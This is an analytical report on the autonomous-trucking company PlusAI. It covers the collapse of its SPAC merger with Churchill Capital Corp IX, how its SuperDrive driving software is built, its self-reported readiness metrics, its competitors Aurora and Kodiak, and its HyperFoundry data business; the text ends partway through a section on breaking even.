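On 7 January PlusAI named two new directors, David Peterschmidt and Harry Harczak, who would join its board when its shares began trading. Peterschmidt had been chief executive of Inktomi, an internet infrastructure company, and chief operating officer of the database company Sybase. Harczak, a former senior partner at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, had been finance chief of the technology retailer CDW when it went public. He would chair PlusAI's audit committee, which would oversee the financial reporting controls that PlusAI had listed among its risks.

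The company also scheduled an analyst day for 28 January, six days before the vote. Liu, Kerrigan, the chief architect Tim Daly and the finance chief Steve Spinner were to present the business, the technology and the plan for selling it. The event gave them a last chance to persuade Churchill's shareholders not to redeem their shares.

Liu called 2026 "an inflection point for us as a company". He based his case to investors on PlusAI's partnerships with truck makers. "Fleets do not want to buy at scale from technology upstarts," he told FreightWaves, and he argued that factory installation was the only way to sell large numbers of self-driving trucks. This was a reasonable argument for PlusAI's choice of partners, but it was less useful to shareholders, who had until early February to decide whether to keep their shares or take about $10.70 a share in cash. Revenue from the trucks was at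 least a year away.

PlusAI had one encouraging precedent in Kodiak AI, a competitor in self-driving trucks that had already reached Nasdaq through a SPAC. De Lombaerde, in *PlusAI lands Traton funding, nears Nasdaq listing*, put Kodiak's value at nearly $1.7 billion in early 2026. Because Kodiak had already merged, that figure is better compared with PlusAI's expected value after its merger than with its $1.2 billion valuation. At $10 a share, the merged PlusAI would have been worth about $1.57 billion with no redemptions, or about $1.31 billion if 90% of the public shares were redeemed. PlusAI was therefore asking investors to value it only a little below a competitor that had already listed.

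If shareholders approved the merger on 3 February, the companies would have two weeks to close it before either could terminate the agreement.

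## 2025 and 2026: what PlusAI's trucks have been shown to do

By the time Churchill's shareholders had to decide whether to redeem their shares, PlusAI's SuperDrive software had driven a truck with no one aboard on a closed test track. On public roads, it drove with a safety driver, a person in the cab who supervises the truck and can take control. The company's paid freight runs in Texas still have a safety driver, according to PlusAI's *Our Software Architecture*.

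### How SuperDrive handles a closed lane

Four of SuperDrive's five parts run on the truck, and the fifth is a remote assistance service. PlusAI says the truck's sensors have a range of up to a kilometer in good conditions. At that range, a truck driving at 65 miles per hour would have at most about 34 seconds between detecting roadworks that close its lane and reaching them.

A neural network called Reflex drives the truck. It uses data from cameras, lidar, radar, GPS and the truck itself to propose several possible paths. Older self-driving software used one program to recognize objects, another to predict their movements and a third to plan. *No Handoffs, No Fumbles* (Ganguli and Saggu, 2026), a paper by two PlusAI engineers, argues that small errors in one program grow in the next. PlusAI therefore trained Reflex to do all three jobs by imitating professional drivers in more than 6 million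 miles of recordings from the company's own trucks. At the roadworks, Reflex looks for a gap in the next lane. It predicts how nearby vehicles will move and how they would respond if the truck began to merge.

In *Inside PlusAI's AV2.0 Approach*, PlusAI's chief architect, Daly (2025), says Reflex is deliberately split in two. The first half turns the sensor data into a map of the scene, and the second half plans from that map. Engineers can inspect the map to find out why the truck made a mistake. They can also train the second half on millions of simulated events, such as a car suddenly cutting in, without simulating the raw sensor data. But the split brings back one of the handoffs Reflex was meant to remove, so the second half can't plan around an object missing from the map. Ganguli and Saggu instead describe a readable scene as an extra output alongside the driving decisions. They also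 mention a newer version still in testing, so the two accounts may describe different generations of the model.

A second model, Reasoning, interprets unusual scenes. PlusAI used a large vision-language model, trained on images, video and text from the internet, to train a smaller one that fits on the truck. It then refined the smaller model with its own driving footage. Reasoning might recognize that cones across a lane mean a detour, or that a waving worker is giving the truck right of way. It suggests a general plan, such as slowing down and changing lanes, and Reflex determines how to carry it out.

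Reasoning processes only one or two frames a second and has no access to the controls, according to *How SuperDrive's Vision-Language Model Tackles the Unexpected* (Ganguli, 2025). At 65 miles per hour, the truck travels 15 to 29 meters between frames. This is fast enough to read a sign about a lane closure half a mile ahead, but too slow to react to a worker who steps into the road, so Reflex has to handle that.

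Guardrails, the third part, is a set of written rules that checks every path from Reflex and rejects any that would cause a collision, leave too little distance to another vehicle or break a traffic law. PlusAI added it because nobody can prove mathematically that a trained network will always choose well. If the next lane were full and Guardrails rejected every path past the roadworks, the truck would make a controlled stop. The rules depend on what the truck has detected, so they can't block a path through an object the truck has missed.

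The fallback system runs on a second computer with its own power supply and monitors the main computer for faults. If the main computer failed on the way to the roadworks, the fallback would switch on the hazard lights and bring the truck to a stop. The fallback has its own cameras but shares its radar with the main system, so a radar fault could affect both.

PlusAI has given different accounts of where the truck would stop. Daly wrote in August 2025 that "just stopping in-lane isn't acceptable" and that the fallback would look for an exit or a frontage road whenever possible. PlusAI's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, which the Texas Department of Public Safety hosts on its website, describes a controlled stop in the lane with the brakes held, and adds in one place that the truck will move to the shoulder when possible. After an in-lane stop, a trained operator aboard could drive the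 truck off the road, but a driverless truck would block the lane until someone arrived.

Remote staff help with problems the truck can't solve alone, such as a road closure that requires a new route. They don't steer or brake the truck. PlusAI plans to leave this remote support to the truck makers.

### The Ohio track tests

PlusAI announced on 30 April 2025 that it had run a truck with nobody in the cab at the Transportation Research Center in Ohio. Engineers introduced faults to see whether the truck would stop safely, as Shchedrina (2025) reported in *Plus completes driver-out autonomous truck testing*. PlusAI's SuperDrive system handled the faults without remote help. The maneuvers included pulling onto the shoulder, stopping in the lane and driving through a construction zone, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

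A closed track suits this kind of test because engineers can cut off a sensor or crash a computer without endangering anyone, and can repeat the test after changing the software. The tests are good evidence that the fallback system works for the faults PlusAI tried, but much weaker evidence of how the truck would handle ordinary traffic, because the engineers decided in advance what it would encounter.

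### Three readiness measures

On 31 July 2025, eight weeks after signing with Churchill, PlusAI (2025) introduced the three readiness measures that it would cite again in its January 2026 announcement. It has updated them every six months. In its August 2026 update, PlusAI (2026) defined them as follows:

- Safety Case Readiness is progress toward completing the engineering evidence needed for safe commercial deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a defined setting.
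- Autonomous Miles Percentage is the share of miles that SuperDrive drives during commercial operations.
- Remote Assistance Free Trips is the share of trips that trucks complete without a remote operator stepping in.

| Period | Safety Case Readiness | Autonomous Miles Percentage | Remote Assistance Free Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 75% | 97% | 69% |
| First half of 2025 | 86.1% | 98.6% | 76.2% |
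| Second half of 2025 | 90.1% | 99.2% | 79.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 93.4% | 99.8% | 85.2% |

PlusAI originally gave whole numbers for the first half of 2025; the decimals come from Truck News' *PlusAI reports improved KPIs ahead of 2027 commercial launch*. Before launching, PlusAI wants to complete 100% of the safety case, which it expects to do in 2027, and make more than 90% of trips without remote help.

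The safety case score rose by 11.1 points in the first half of 2025, then by 4.0 and 3.3 points in the next two half-years. If it kept rising by 3.3 points every six months, it would reach 100% in the middle of 2027, in time for the planned launch. But the last items in a safety case may well be the hardest. The 93.4% score measures how much of the work PlusAI has finished, not how safely the truck drives.

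PlusAI also decides what the work includes. It describes its safety case framework, published on its website, as a working document. It is reasonable to revise the framework as engineers learn more, but adding or removing items can change the score without any change in the truck.

About one trip in seven still needed remote help in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 driverless trucks making one trip a day would have about 148 trips a day needing help, or just under 100 if PlusAI met its target. Needing help doesn't make a trip dangerous, but it adds staffing costs. The score is also harder to interpret while safety drivers are aboard, because they can solve problems that a driverless truck would have to refer to a remote operator. Its meaning therefore depends heavily on how PlusAI counts those cases.

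### SuperDrive 6.0 and the Texas trial

PlusAI released SuperDrive 6.0 in the first half of 2026, mainly adding night driving and the ability to handle construction zones. The company took about a year to turn SuperDrive's construction-zone demonstration on the Ohio track into a feature for public roads.

Both abilities matter on Interstate 35 in Texas, where PlusAI is running a trial with International, a truck maker, and Ryder, a truck leasing and logistics company. International (2026) announced the trial on 31 March. An International LT truck with factory-installed sensors carries freight for one of Ryder's customers between Laredo and Temple, a round trip of more than 600 miles. A safety driver is in the cab on every run.

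Sources give different start dates for the trial. *Transforming Transportation with Physical AI* (2026), PlusAI's investor presentation for the later Texas Ventures III deal, gives September 2025, while FreightWaves' *International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane* gives November. At the time of the announcement, FleetOwner reported that the truck had been running for over four months, which fits November better. The September date might include preparatory runs.

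International reported that every delivery arrived on time, that the pre-trip inspection took less than 30 minutes and that fuel efficiency improved. SuperDrive drove 92% of the route. By the time of the investor presentation, the trial had covered more than 75,000 miles in more than 125 runs, or about 600 miles a run. The truck probably doesn't run every day, although International and PlusAI call the route daily. Most of the presentation's data go up to 1 June 2026. If the trial figures do too, the truck averaged about four runs a week counting from the start of November, or a little over three counting from September.

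The 92% is hard to reconcile with PlusAI's own score for autonomous miles. At 92%, the safety driver drives about 48 miles of a 600-mile run. At 99.8%, the driver would drive just over one mile, and at the 99.2% of late 2025, about five. The two percentages can't measure the same miles in the same way. PlusAI may exclude stretches where it doesn't intend SuperDrive to drive, such as some local streets or, before version 6.0, roadworks. That would be reasonable for tracking the software's reliability, but a customer who wants no driver in the cab needs the truck to drive the whole route itself.

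The on-time record also depends partly on the safety driver. According to the plan for emergency crews, SuperDrive can drive at up to 65 miles per hour, in sustained winds of up to 35 miles per hour, and in light to moderate rain. In a heavier storm, a safety driver can take over and still deliver on time, while a driverless truck would have to stop or wait.

### What supervised miles can show

The trial is useful evidence that PlusAI's software can do commercial work. The truck carries real freight on a busy road, on a customer's schedule, and International can find out how often the equipment breaks down and how long inspections take. None of the four results International published measures how safely the truck drove.

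Even a crash-free trial of 75,000 miles would prove little about safety. If crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of completing n miles without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3 ÷ n. So 75,000 miles without a crash would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate worse than one crash per 25,000 miles. According to PlusAI's presentation, an ordinary truck with a human driver covers about 86,000 miles a year. At one crash per 25,000 miles, it would crash more than three times a year, which no fleet would accept. Ruling out a rate worse than one crash per million miles would take about 3 million miles without a crash.

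Having a safety driver on board weakens the evidence further. The driver may have prevented some of the avoided crashes, and a mileage total doesn't separate those from the ones SuperDrive avoided by itself. To estimate how a truck with no driver would have done, engineers have to review each takeover and work out, usually in simulation, what would have happened if nobody had intervened. This is one reason developers put so much effort into safety cases, which can combine road miles with simulations and fault tests. But a safety case is more persuasive when someone outside the company has examined it, and PlusAI chose, calculated and published its three scores itself. International's report on the trial comes from a second company, but that company hopes to sell the same trucks.

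### Aurora and Kodiak

Two competitors have gone further than PlusAI. One of them, Aurora, began commercial driverless trucking in May 2025. By June 2026 its autonomous trucks had covered 440,000 miles, almost six times the distance in PlusAI's Texas trial, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Some of those miles probably had a person aboard, because a couple of weeks after the launch Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs of Paccar's trucks. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive repeated that the company had no plans yet to take them out, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Aurora's mileage isn't statistical proof of safety either, since by the same calculation 440,000 miles without a crash would rule out only a rate worse than about one every 147,000 miles.

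Paccar's decision shows that a truck maker can keep people in the cab even when the software developer is ready to remove them. That is a risk for PlusAI, which depends on truck makers more than Aurora does.

In July 2026 Aurora launched driverless trucks based on the International LT, the same model as in PlusAI's trial, with its second-generation hardware. The engineering company Roush, rather than the truck's manufacturer, fits the equipment and hopes to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). This counts against Liu's argument that factory installation is the only way to sell self-driving trucks in large numbers, although 1,000 a year is still small, and Aurora itself is working with Paccar to install its next generation of hardware on the assembly line.

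Aurora's best-known order, 500 trucks for the freight carrier Hirschbach, is less firm than the purchase agreement Paxton describes. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Aurora's second-quarter results, describes it as a memorandum of understanding from April, with the trucks to enter service in 2027 and 2028. Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks running by the end of 2026.

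Kodiak started with a simpler job. Since December 2024, its trucks have driven without anyone in the cab for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks there had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). This work shows that Kodiak can run and maintain a fleet with empty cabs, which PlusAI hasn't yet done commercially, but the trucks drive too slowly to show whether Kodiak's software can handle a highway.

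Kodiak has a separate safety case for highways and publishes the percentage of its claims and evidence that are "materially complete". Kodiak AI (2026) reported 84% in February, 91% in July and 93% at the end of August. PlusAI reported 93.4% for the first half of the year, but each company decides what its own safety case has to contain, so the two could still have had very different amounts of work left. Kodiak's score rose six points in the next two months, to 99% by the end of October, while PlusAI's had taken six months to rise 3.3 points.

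Kodiak plans to start with freight for IKEA on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. In September its trucks were completing runs from Lancaster, just south of Dallas, to Houston without intervention (WBAP, *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch*, 2026). In November it still expected to launch by the end of the year (Wallace, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026), and it signed a deal to equip 75 driverless trucks for the carrier DTL Transport. It had not launched by 1 December (Fisher, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026). Kodiak won't start until its safety case is complete, and it was still waiting at least a month after the case reached 99%.

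If Kodiak meets its deadline and PlusAI launches in 2027, PlusAI could trail Kodiak on the highway by anywhere from a few months to a year. It would trail Aurora by at least a year and a half. PlusAI may catch up in number of trucks if truck makers can build its trucks on their normal production lines, but in the meantime it has no driverless commercial record to show customers or investors.

### The rules for a 2027 launch

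PlusAI plans to launch in Texas, which allows trucks to drive on public roads with nobody in the cab. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before operating such vehicles commercially, and to explain to the state how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. PlusAI's plan for emergency crews covers only trucks with trained operators aboard, who take control whenever police or firefighters approach. Before launching, PlusAI would have to replace those instructions with ones for an empty cab. For example, its staff can't unlock the doors remotely, so crews would need to get the key from a lockbox behind the cab or force their way in.

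California opened its roads to self-driving heavy trucks only in 2026. Aurora and Kodiak AI received the first test permits in August, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). A few days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to repeal the new rules. Kodiak described its permit as "drivered", meaning a person must be in the cab. According to PlusAI's presentation, companies may operate without a driver in California only after substantial testing with one.

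PlusAI lists public roads in California among the places where SuperDrive can operate, but a driverless launch there in 2027 looks unlikely. PlusAI would first have to complete the supervised testing, and the lawsuit could remove the rules. Neither problem would stop a launch in Texas, and the Laredo–Temple route lies entirely within that state.

Routes across several states are more difficult because a driverless truck must be legal in every state it enters. PlusAI's presentation divides the states into those that expressly allow driverless trucks, those that allow only testing, and those with no law on the subject, which PlusAI interprets as permission. PlusAI says the Build America 250 Act, a bill in Congress that it describes as bipartisan, would allow self-driving trucks throughout the country. PlusAI doesn't need the bill to start in Texas, but without it, truck makers would have to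 work out state by state where their customers could use the trucks.

In Europe, by contrast, self-driving vehicles are prohibited in any country that hasn't expressly permitted them, according to the same presentation. PlusAI's first project in southern Europe is a partnership with the Spanish logistics company Sesé and the regional government of Aragon.

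## January to April 2026: the postponed vote and the end of the Churchill merger

On 27 January 2026, a week before the planned vote, Churchill postponed its shareholder meeting from 3 to 11 February. The board wanted more time to talk to shareholders, including about PlusAI's expanded partnership with the truck maker Traton, according to Churchill Capital Corp IX's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of that date. Churchill had reported the partnership to the SEC the day before. The partnership was supposed to bring PlusAI up to $25 million for research and development, but the companies had signed only a non-binding agreement and were still negotiating terms.

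The delay also gave shareholders longer to decide whether to redeem their shares for cash. The redemption deadline was two business days before the meeting, so it moved from 30 January to 9 February. Shareholders who had asked to redeem could withdraw their requests until then. Under the original timetable, Churchill would have had only two days after PlusAI's analyst day on 28 January to persuade them to do so.

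On 9 February, the day redemptions were due to close under the new deadline, Churchill postponed the meeting again, to 15 April "or such other date" as it might announce. This time the board cited "current market conditions", according to Churchill Capital Corp IX's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2026). The final date would also depend on when PlusAI's auditors finished their work on its 2025 accounts. On 31 March, Churchill postponed the vote a third time, by nine days to 24 April.

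| Announced | New date for the vote | New redemption deadline | What the companies gave as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 February | 9 February | Time to talk to shareholders, including about Traton |
| 9 February | 15 April, or another date | 13 April | Market conditions; the date also depended on PlusAI's 2025 audit |
| 31 March | 24 April | 22 April | None stated, but Churchill filed an amendment to the Form S-4 the same day |
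| 21 April | Cancelled | Cancelled | Market conditions |

Churchill Capital Corp IX announced every change before the redemption deadline, so redemption requests never became final and neither company published a count. By 9 February the board could probably see how many requests had come in. A large number would explain why it postponed the meeting on the last possible day, but that is a guess. Churchill still had all 29,475,000 of its Class A shares outstanding on 5 February, but this doesn't show how many shareholders had asked to redeem, because a SPAC pays redeeming shareholders only when the merger goes ahead.

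Churchill kept 7 January as the record date through every postponement, so only investors who held shares that day could vote on the merger. A vote on 24 April would have come 107 days later. An investor who sold in February could still vote in April, while the buyer could redeem the shares but not vote.

The second postponement delayed the merger past 17 February, after which either company could end the agreement on its own. Neither did so for two months, which suggests that both still hoped to complete the merger.

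### Why the companies had to amend the Form S-4

The latest audited accounts in the registration statement that took effect on 12 January would have been for 2024, because 2025 had ended only twelve days earlier and PlusAI's auditors were still working on the 2025 accounts in February. That is normal for a vote in early February, but by mid-April the 2024 accounts would have been more than 15 months old.

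After the SEC declares a registration statement effective, the companies must keep it up to date for as long as they are offering shares under it. They can usually report a small development in a short supplement, but for a fundamental change they file a post-effective amendment, which the SEC must also declare effective. For a company like PlusAI, new annual accounts can easily contain such a change, since they may show a much bigger loss or a shortage of cash. Shareholders would want to know that before choosing between keeping their shares and taking about $10.80 a share in cash.

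PlusAI's *Churchill Capital Corp IX Announces Filing of Post-Effective Amendment* (2026) gives no reason for the amendment. The likely reason is the audit, because Churchill made the meeting date dependent on it in February and filed the amendment seven weeks later.

The announcement also states that Churchill would mail the final shareholder documents after the registration statement became effective, although Churchill had said in January and February that they were already mailed. The new wording may be old boilerplate, but it is consistent with a document that needed SEC clearance a second time. If the 20-day minimum notice period applied again, Churchill had to send out the amended version by 4 April, four days after filing it. A slow response from the SEC could have upset the April timetable too, though neither company cited this as a reason for what happened next.

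### The termination

On 7 April Liu updated investors on the business and told them, "We believe now is the right time to enter the public markets," according to FleetOwner's *PlusAI and SPAC partner spike merger plan* (2026). On 20 April the companies signed a termination agreement.

PlusAI and Churchill ended the merger by mutual consent "due to market conditions", according to Churchill Capital Corp IX's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 21 April. Churchill cancelled the meeting and the redemption deadline, which was two days away. It mentioned no termination fee or release of legal claims in its notice. Companies often include a release in such agreements, and the notice was short, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was no release. By contrast, Hennessy had stated in 2021 that neither side owed a fee.

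PlusAI (2026) gave the same reason in its own statement and then discussed its next fundraising, which Liu said existing investors supported. A week later, a representative told Transport Topics that those investors "have committed to participate in our next round of capital raise" (*PlusAI Scraps Plans for Public Listing a Second Time*, 2026). PlusAI didn't give an amount, date or valuation, or say which investors had committed. Wasson, in *PlusAI terminates SPAC deal with Churchill Capital IX*, listed Sequoia Capital China, FountainVest, ClearVue, Amazon and Mayfield among the existing investors.

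PlusAI could cite this support the day after signing the termination agreement, so it had probably begun discussing a private round while the merger was still officially going ahead. It needed another source of money. Early in the year, Liu had expected the Churchill deal to bring in several hundred million dollars, enough to reach a commercial launch without raising more.

A spokesperson told Trucking Dive that the termination would not affect the Traton partnership and that PlusAI still planned to launch in 2027, starting in Texas.

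### Were market conditions to blame?

The market for newly merged companies did get worse. The median seven-day return in Houlihan Capital's figures turned negative in the first quarter of 2026 and fell further in the second. Churchill's board postponed the vote in February, during that decline, so its explanation was at least plausible.

But 22 other companies completed SPAC mergers in the first half of the year, including the self-driving freight company Einride. Klein's own group also completed one, between Churchill Capital Corp X and the quantum computing company Infleqtion. PrivSource's *PlusAI to Merge with Churchill Capital Corp IX (Churchill IX)* (2026) lists that merger as completed in an item dated 16 February, one week after Churchill IX postponed the PlusAI vote because of the market.

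The two Churchill shells had the same management and faced the same market. The obvious difference was their share price. While their mergers were pending, Churchill X traded far above its offer price, while Churchill IX traded at roughly the value of its cash per share.

By April it was trading below that value. Google Finance's *Churchill Capital Corp IX* shows a price of $10.66 on 1 April. The redemption price had been about $10.70 at the end of 2025 and reached about $10.89 by late July. If it rose at a steady rate in between, it was

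$10.70 + ($0.19 × 91 ÷ 209) ≈ $10.78

on 1 April, where 91 is the number of days since the end of the year and 209 the number of days until the July payout. The shares were therefore about 12 cents, or 1.1%, cheaper than the cash behind them.

Before the vote, a SPAC share is worth its cash redemption value plus the value of being able to keep it. If investors think the merged company could trade at $13, they will pay more than the redemption price. The shares traded below the cash value, which means investors saw almost no chance of that. They had traded above it earlier, reaching $11.66 at some point in the previous twelve months. A shareholder who redeemed then instead of selling would have given up about a dollar a share.

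The discount is also a sign that investors doubted the merger would close on schedule. Someone who bought at $10.66 on 1 April and redeemed on 22 April would have received about $10.80, a gain of 1.3% in roughly three weeks. That is a very good return on money held in government securities, and professional SPAC investors would normally have bought shares until the discount disappeared. But they would have received the money only if the merger closed. Thin trading may also explain some of the discount, since an average of only about 14,000 shares traded each day.

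The share price rose after the companies called off the merger. It closed at $10.78 on 15 May, according to MarketBeat's *Churchill Capital Corp IX 5/15/2026 Earnings Report* (2026). The cash behind each share was then worth about $10.82 by the same estimate. Interest accounted for about 4 cents of the 12-cent rise since 1 April. The remaining gain of roughly 8 cents is small, but the price would more likely have fallen if shareholders had regretted losing the merger.

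Nearly every public shareholder would therefore probably have redeemed. The Churchill deal seems to have had no PIPE to replace the cash, so PlusAI would have received a small fraction of the several hundred million dollars that Liu had expected. "Market conditions" was probably accurate in that investors did not want this merger on these terms, but it is less convincing as a claim that the market was closed to every company.

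### Which side had reason to stop?

Churchill's deadline doesn't explain the timing. Because it had a signed agreement, it had until 6 August rather than 6 May to complete a merger, so in April it still had more than three months. It could also have asked shareholders for an extension. But it had very little money of its own. It held $2,469 in cash outside the trust at the end of 2025 and warned of substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern. In January it had borrowed $250,000 from its sponsor under a loan agreement for up to $1.5 million.

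Cancelling the merger was expensive for the sponsor. Its 7.9 million founder and private shares would have been worth about $24 million even if the merged company had fallen to $3 a share, but they would be worth nothing in a liquidation. Finding another target wasn't realistic, because only 108 days remained between the termination and the August deadline, and the SEC's review of PlusAI's registration statement alone had taken 115 days.

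PlusAI had more to gain from ending the merger than from completing it. If shareholders had redeemed 90% of the public shares, which was about the median in early 2026, the trust would have delivered about $31 million, or about $21 million after the underwriters' deferred fee but before legal and other costs. In exchange, the sponsor and the remaining public shareholders would have owned 10.8 million shares in the merged company, so PlusAI would have raised money at less than $2 a share. A private investor who paid $5 a share, half the price in the merger agreement, would have provided $54 million for the same number of shares.

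PlusAI agreed in September 2025 to delete the $100 million condition, giving up its right to refuse a deal with too little cash. But after 17 February, it could end the agreement for any reason. Judging by incentives alone, PlusAI is therefore more likely than Churchill to have wanted to end the merger.

That conclusion is uncertain. A listing has some value apart from the cash it raises, and PlusAI still wanted one, as its deal with Texas Ventures III five months later showed. Klein's group was also still running other SPACs, which would have been harder to sell to investors and targets if the merger had closed with almost no cash and then collapsed. The companies said only that the decision was mutual.

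### Kodiak and Agility: mergers with committed money

Kodiak, PlusAI's competitor in self-driving trucks, closed its merger with Ares Acquisition Corporation II in September 2025 and raised more than $275 million before expenses. Kodiak had committed financing in addition to the money in Ares's trust. To raise as much from its trust alone, Churchill would have needed the holders of about 89% of its public shares not to redeem. In the quarter when Kodiak closed, only about a fifth of shares went unredeemed in the average SPAC merger.

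Kodiak also had better timing, listing on Nasdaq before returns turned negative. Its valuation of nearly $1.7 billion in early 2026 was an encouraging precedent for PlusAI, but investors could also buy shares in Kodiak or Aurora without waiting to find out how much cash PlusAI would have after redemptions.

A later merger by Klein's group shows how committed money changes the outcome. The robot maker Agility Robotics merged with Churchill Capital Corp XI on 4 November 2026. According to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026), shareholders redeemed about 25.5 million shares for $261.8 million, or 61% of the trust. That left $164.1 million in the trust, and a PIPE added $201 million.

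| | Churchill IX and PlusAI, if 61% had redeemed | Churchill XI and Agility |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the trust | about $118 million | $164.1 million |
| PIPE | none | $201.0 million |
| Total before expenses | about $118 million | $365.1 million |
| Total if everyone had redeemed | $0 | $201.0 million |

The last row matters most to a company planning its spending. Agility could count on about $201 million even if every public shareholder redeemed, provided the PIPE investors paid and the merger closed, while PlusAI had no such minimum.

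Agility had also raised $100 million in July through simple agreements for future equity, which PlusAI had used too. At closing, these converted into nearly 13 million shares, or about $7.72 per share. The July investors thus paid 23% less than the PIPE investors, who paid $10, but Agility received their money months before the merger and regardless of how many shareholders redeemed.

The PIPE does not explain all of Agility's success. Investors commit money to companies they already like, and public shareholders of those companies are also less likely to redeem. Agility was also in a different line of business, had about twice the valuation, and closed its deal more than six months after PlusAI gave up. PlusAI might have looked for a PIPE and found that nobody wanted to invest at a $1.2 billion valuation. In that case, the same weak demand that kept Churchill's share price down would also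 explain the missing PIPE.

### Churchill's liquidation

Churchill did not find another target. It kept operating after 6 May, so it evidently relied on the later deadline. To use it, Churchill's articles required only that it had signed an agreement by that date, so the PlusAI agreement may have counted even though the companies had since cancelled it.

On 14 July Churchill Capital Corp IX (2026) announced that it could not complete a merger in time and would return the trust money to its public shareholders. It expected to pay about $10.89 for each of the 28.75 million public shares by 28 July, or about $313 million in total. Trading was to end on 27 July, after which the company would dissolve.

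Investors who bought at $10 in the IPO and held on therefore made 8.9% in a little over two years. That is just under 4% a year, about what they could have earned on government bills. Their warrants expired worthless. Anyone who bought at the peak of $11.66 lost about 7%.

The sponsor had waived its claim on the trust, so it lost the $7.25 million it paid for its private units and the $25,000 it paid for its founder shares. It may also have lost some of the money it lent to Churchill. However, one of its affiliates had been charging Churchill $30,000 a month for office space and support. The underwriters never received their deferred fee.

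Churchill's administrative costs rose from $0.8 million in 2024 to $3.9 million in 2025, probably in large part because of the PlusAI merger. PlusAI had to pay its own lawyers and auditors during the ten and a half months between signing and termination, and it received no money from the trust.

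## 2026: PlusAI's revenue, costs and business plan

On 7 April 2026, two weeks before it gave up the Churchill merger, PlusAI held a business update call for investors. In its announcement of the call, PlusAI (2026) aimed for positive free cash flow in 2027, meaning it would take in more cash than it spent. PlusAI doesn't expect revenue from SuperDrive before 2027, so the target depends mostly on HyperFoundry, a collection of driving data and development tools that PlusAI built for its own software and now sells to other companies.

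### What HyperFoundry sells

A company developing driver assistance or self-driving software needs labeled recordings of real traffic to train it. Collecting them takes years and a fleet of vehicles with sensors. By January 2026, PlusAI had more than 7 million miles of recordings from the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan, according to its investor presentation. PlusAI is releasing HyperFoundry in three parts.

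| Part | What the customer gets | On sale | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Factory | Driving recordings and automatic labeling | Now | Vehicle makers developing driver assistance, parts suppliers, AI labs, data companies, robotics companies |
| Model Factory | Trained driving models small enough to run in a vehicle | Second half of 2026 | Vehicle makers, defense, robotics, mining |
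| SimVerse | Simulation and testing tools | 2027 | Vehicle makers, parts suppliers, robotics companies |

PlusAI sells data recorded by its trucks, such as a drive past roadworks, in several forms. A customer can buy the raw camera, lidar and radar data, or a version with every lane and object marked in three dimensions. Another version adds labels that explain what a self-driving system would do in the scene and why. PlusAI can also rebuild the scene as a 3D model, so a developer can test how it would look from a different camera position.

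PlusAI pays only once to collect a recording and can sell it many times, unless a customer demands exclusive rights. These repeat sales could make HyperFoundry very profitable. But a customer whose vehicles carry different sensors may need new recordings, which PlusAI offers to collect on request. These cost more to supply than existing recordings.

Other companies already make a lot of money from development tools. *Applied Intuition at $830M/year up 2x YoY* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that Applied Intuition, which began with simulation and testing software, had $830 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, twice as much as a year earlier. When PlusAI starts selling SimVerse in 2027, it will face this much larger competitor, which already works with Traton, HyperFoundry's only announced customer.

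### The $25 million from Traton

PlusAI has earned $25 million from HyperFoundry, all under one contract with Traton, the Autonomy Acceleration Program Agreement. It had the contract by 26 March and said in April that it expected to deliver the work in the first half of the year. PlusAI reported in a later investor presentation that it had recognized the full amount as revenue, so it seems to have delivered roughly on schedule. Recognized revenue is money recorded as earned, which the customer may not have paid yet.

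Traton had also offered PlusAI "up to $25 million" in January. The companies' descriptions indicate that this was a separate arrangement:

| | January research funding | HyperFoundry contract |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $25 million | $25 million |
| Purpose | Faster development of Level 4 trucks and factory installation of SuperDrive | Data, tools and services for Traton's driver-assistance program |
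| Status when announced | Non-binding letter of intent | Signed contract |
| Timing | Payments on an agreed work schedule | Delivery expected in the first half of 2026 |

According to Churchill Capital Corp IX's *Form 8-K* (2026), the companies expected to sign a definitive research agreement only after the Churchill merger closed. The merger never closed, but the HyperFoundry contract was in place by March. In April, Transport Topics also treated the research funding and HyperFoundry as separate matters.

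However, the January offer may have become the HyperFoundry contract. PlusAI signed the contract within two months of the offer, for the same amount, and the name HyperFoundry fits the January plan to accelerate research. PlusAI mentions no other $25 million from Traton in its later presentation. Counting $25 million from Traton in 2026 is therefore safer than counting $50 million.

The letter of intent also included a warrant that would have let Traton buy up to 5 million shares in the merged company at $11.50 each. Traton could have exercised a quarter of the warrant once the company had earned $100 million from Traton, another quarter at $200 million and the rest at $400 million. Volkswagen Group's *TRATON GROUP and PlusAI expand global partnership* adds that only revenue from Traton trucks with SuperDrive would count, which would have excluded data sales. The companies called the $25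 million in research money "non-dilutive", which was true of the money itself, but the warrant could have diluted other shareholders.

### Can PlusAI break even in 2027?

The table below compares PlusAI's operating expenses with its revenue targets for HyperFoundry, in millions of dollars. The expenses are non-GAAP, which here means they exclude stock-based pay of $4.1 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

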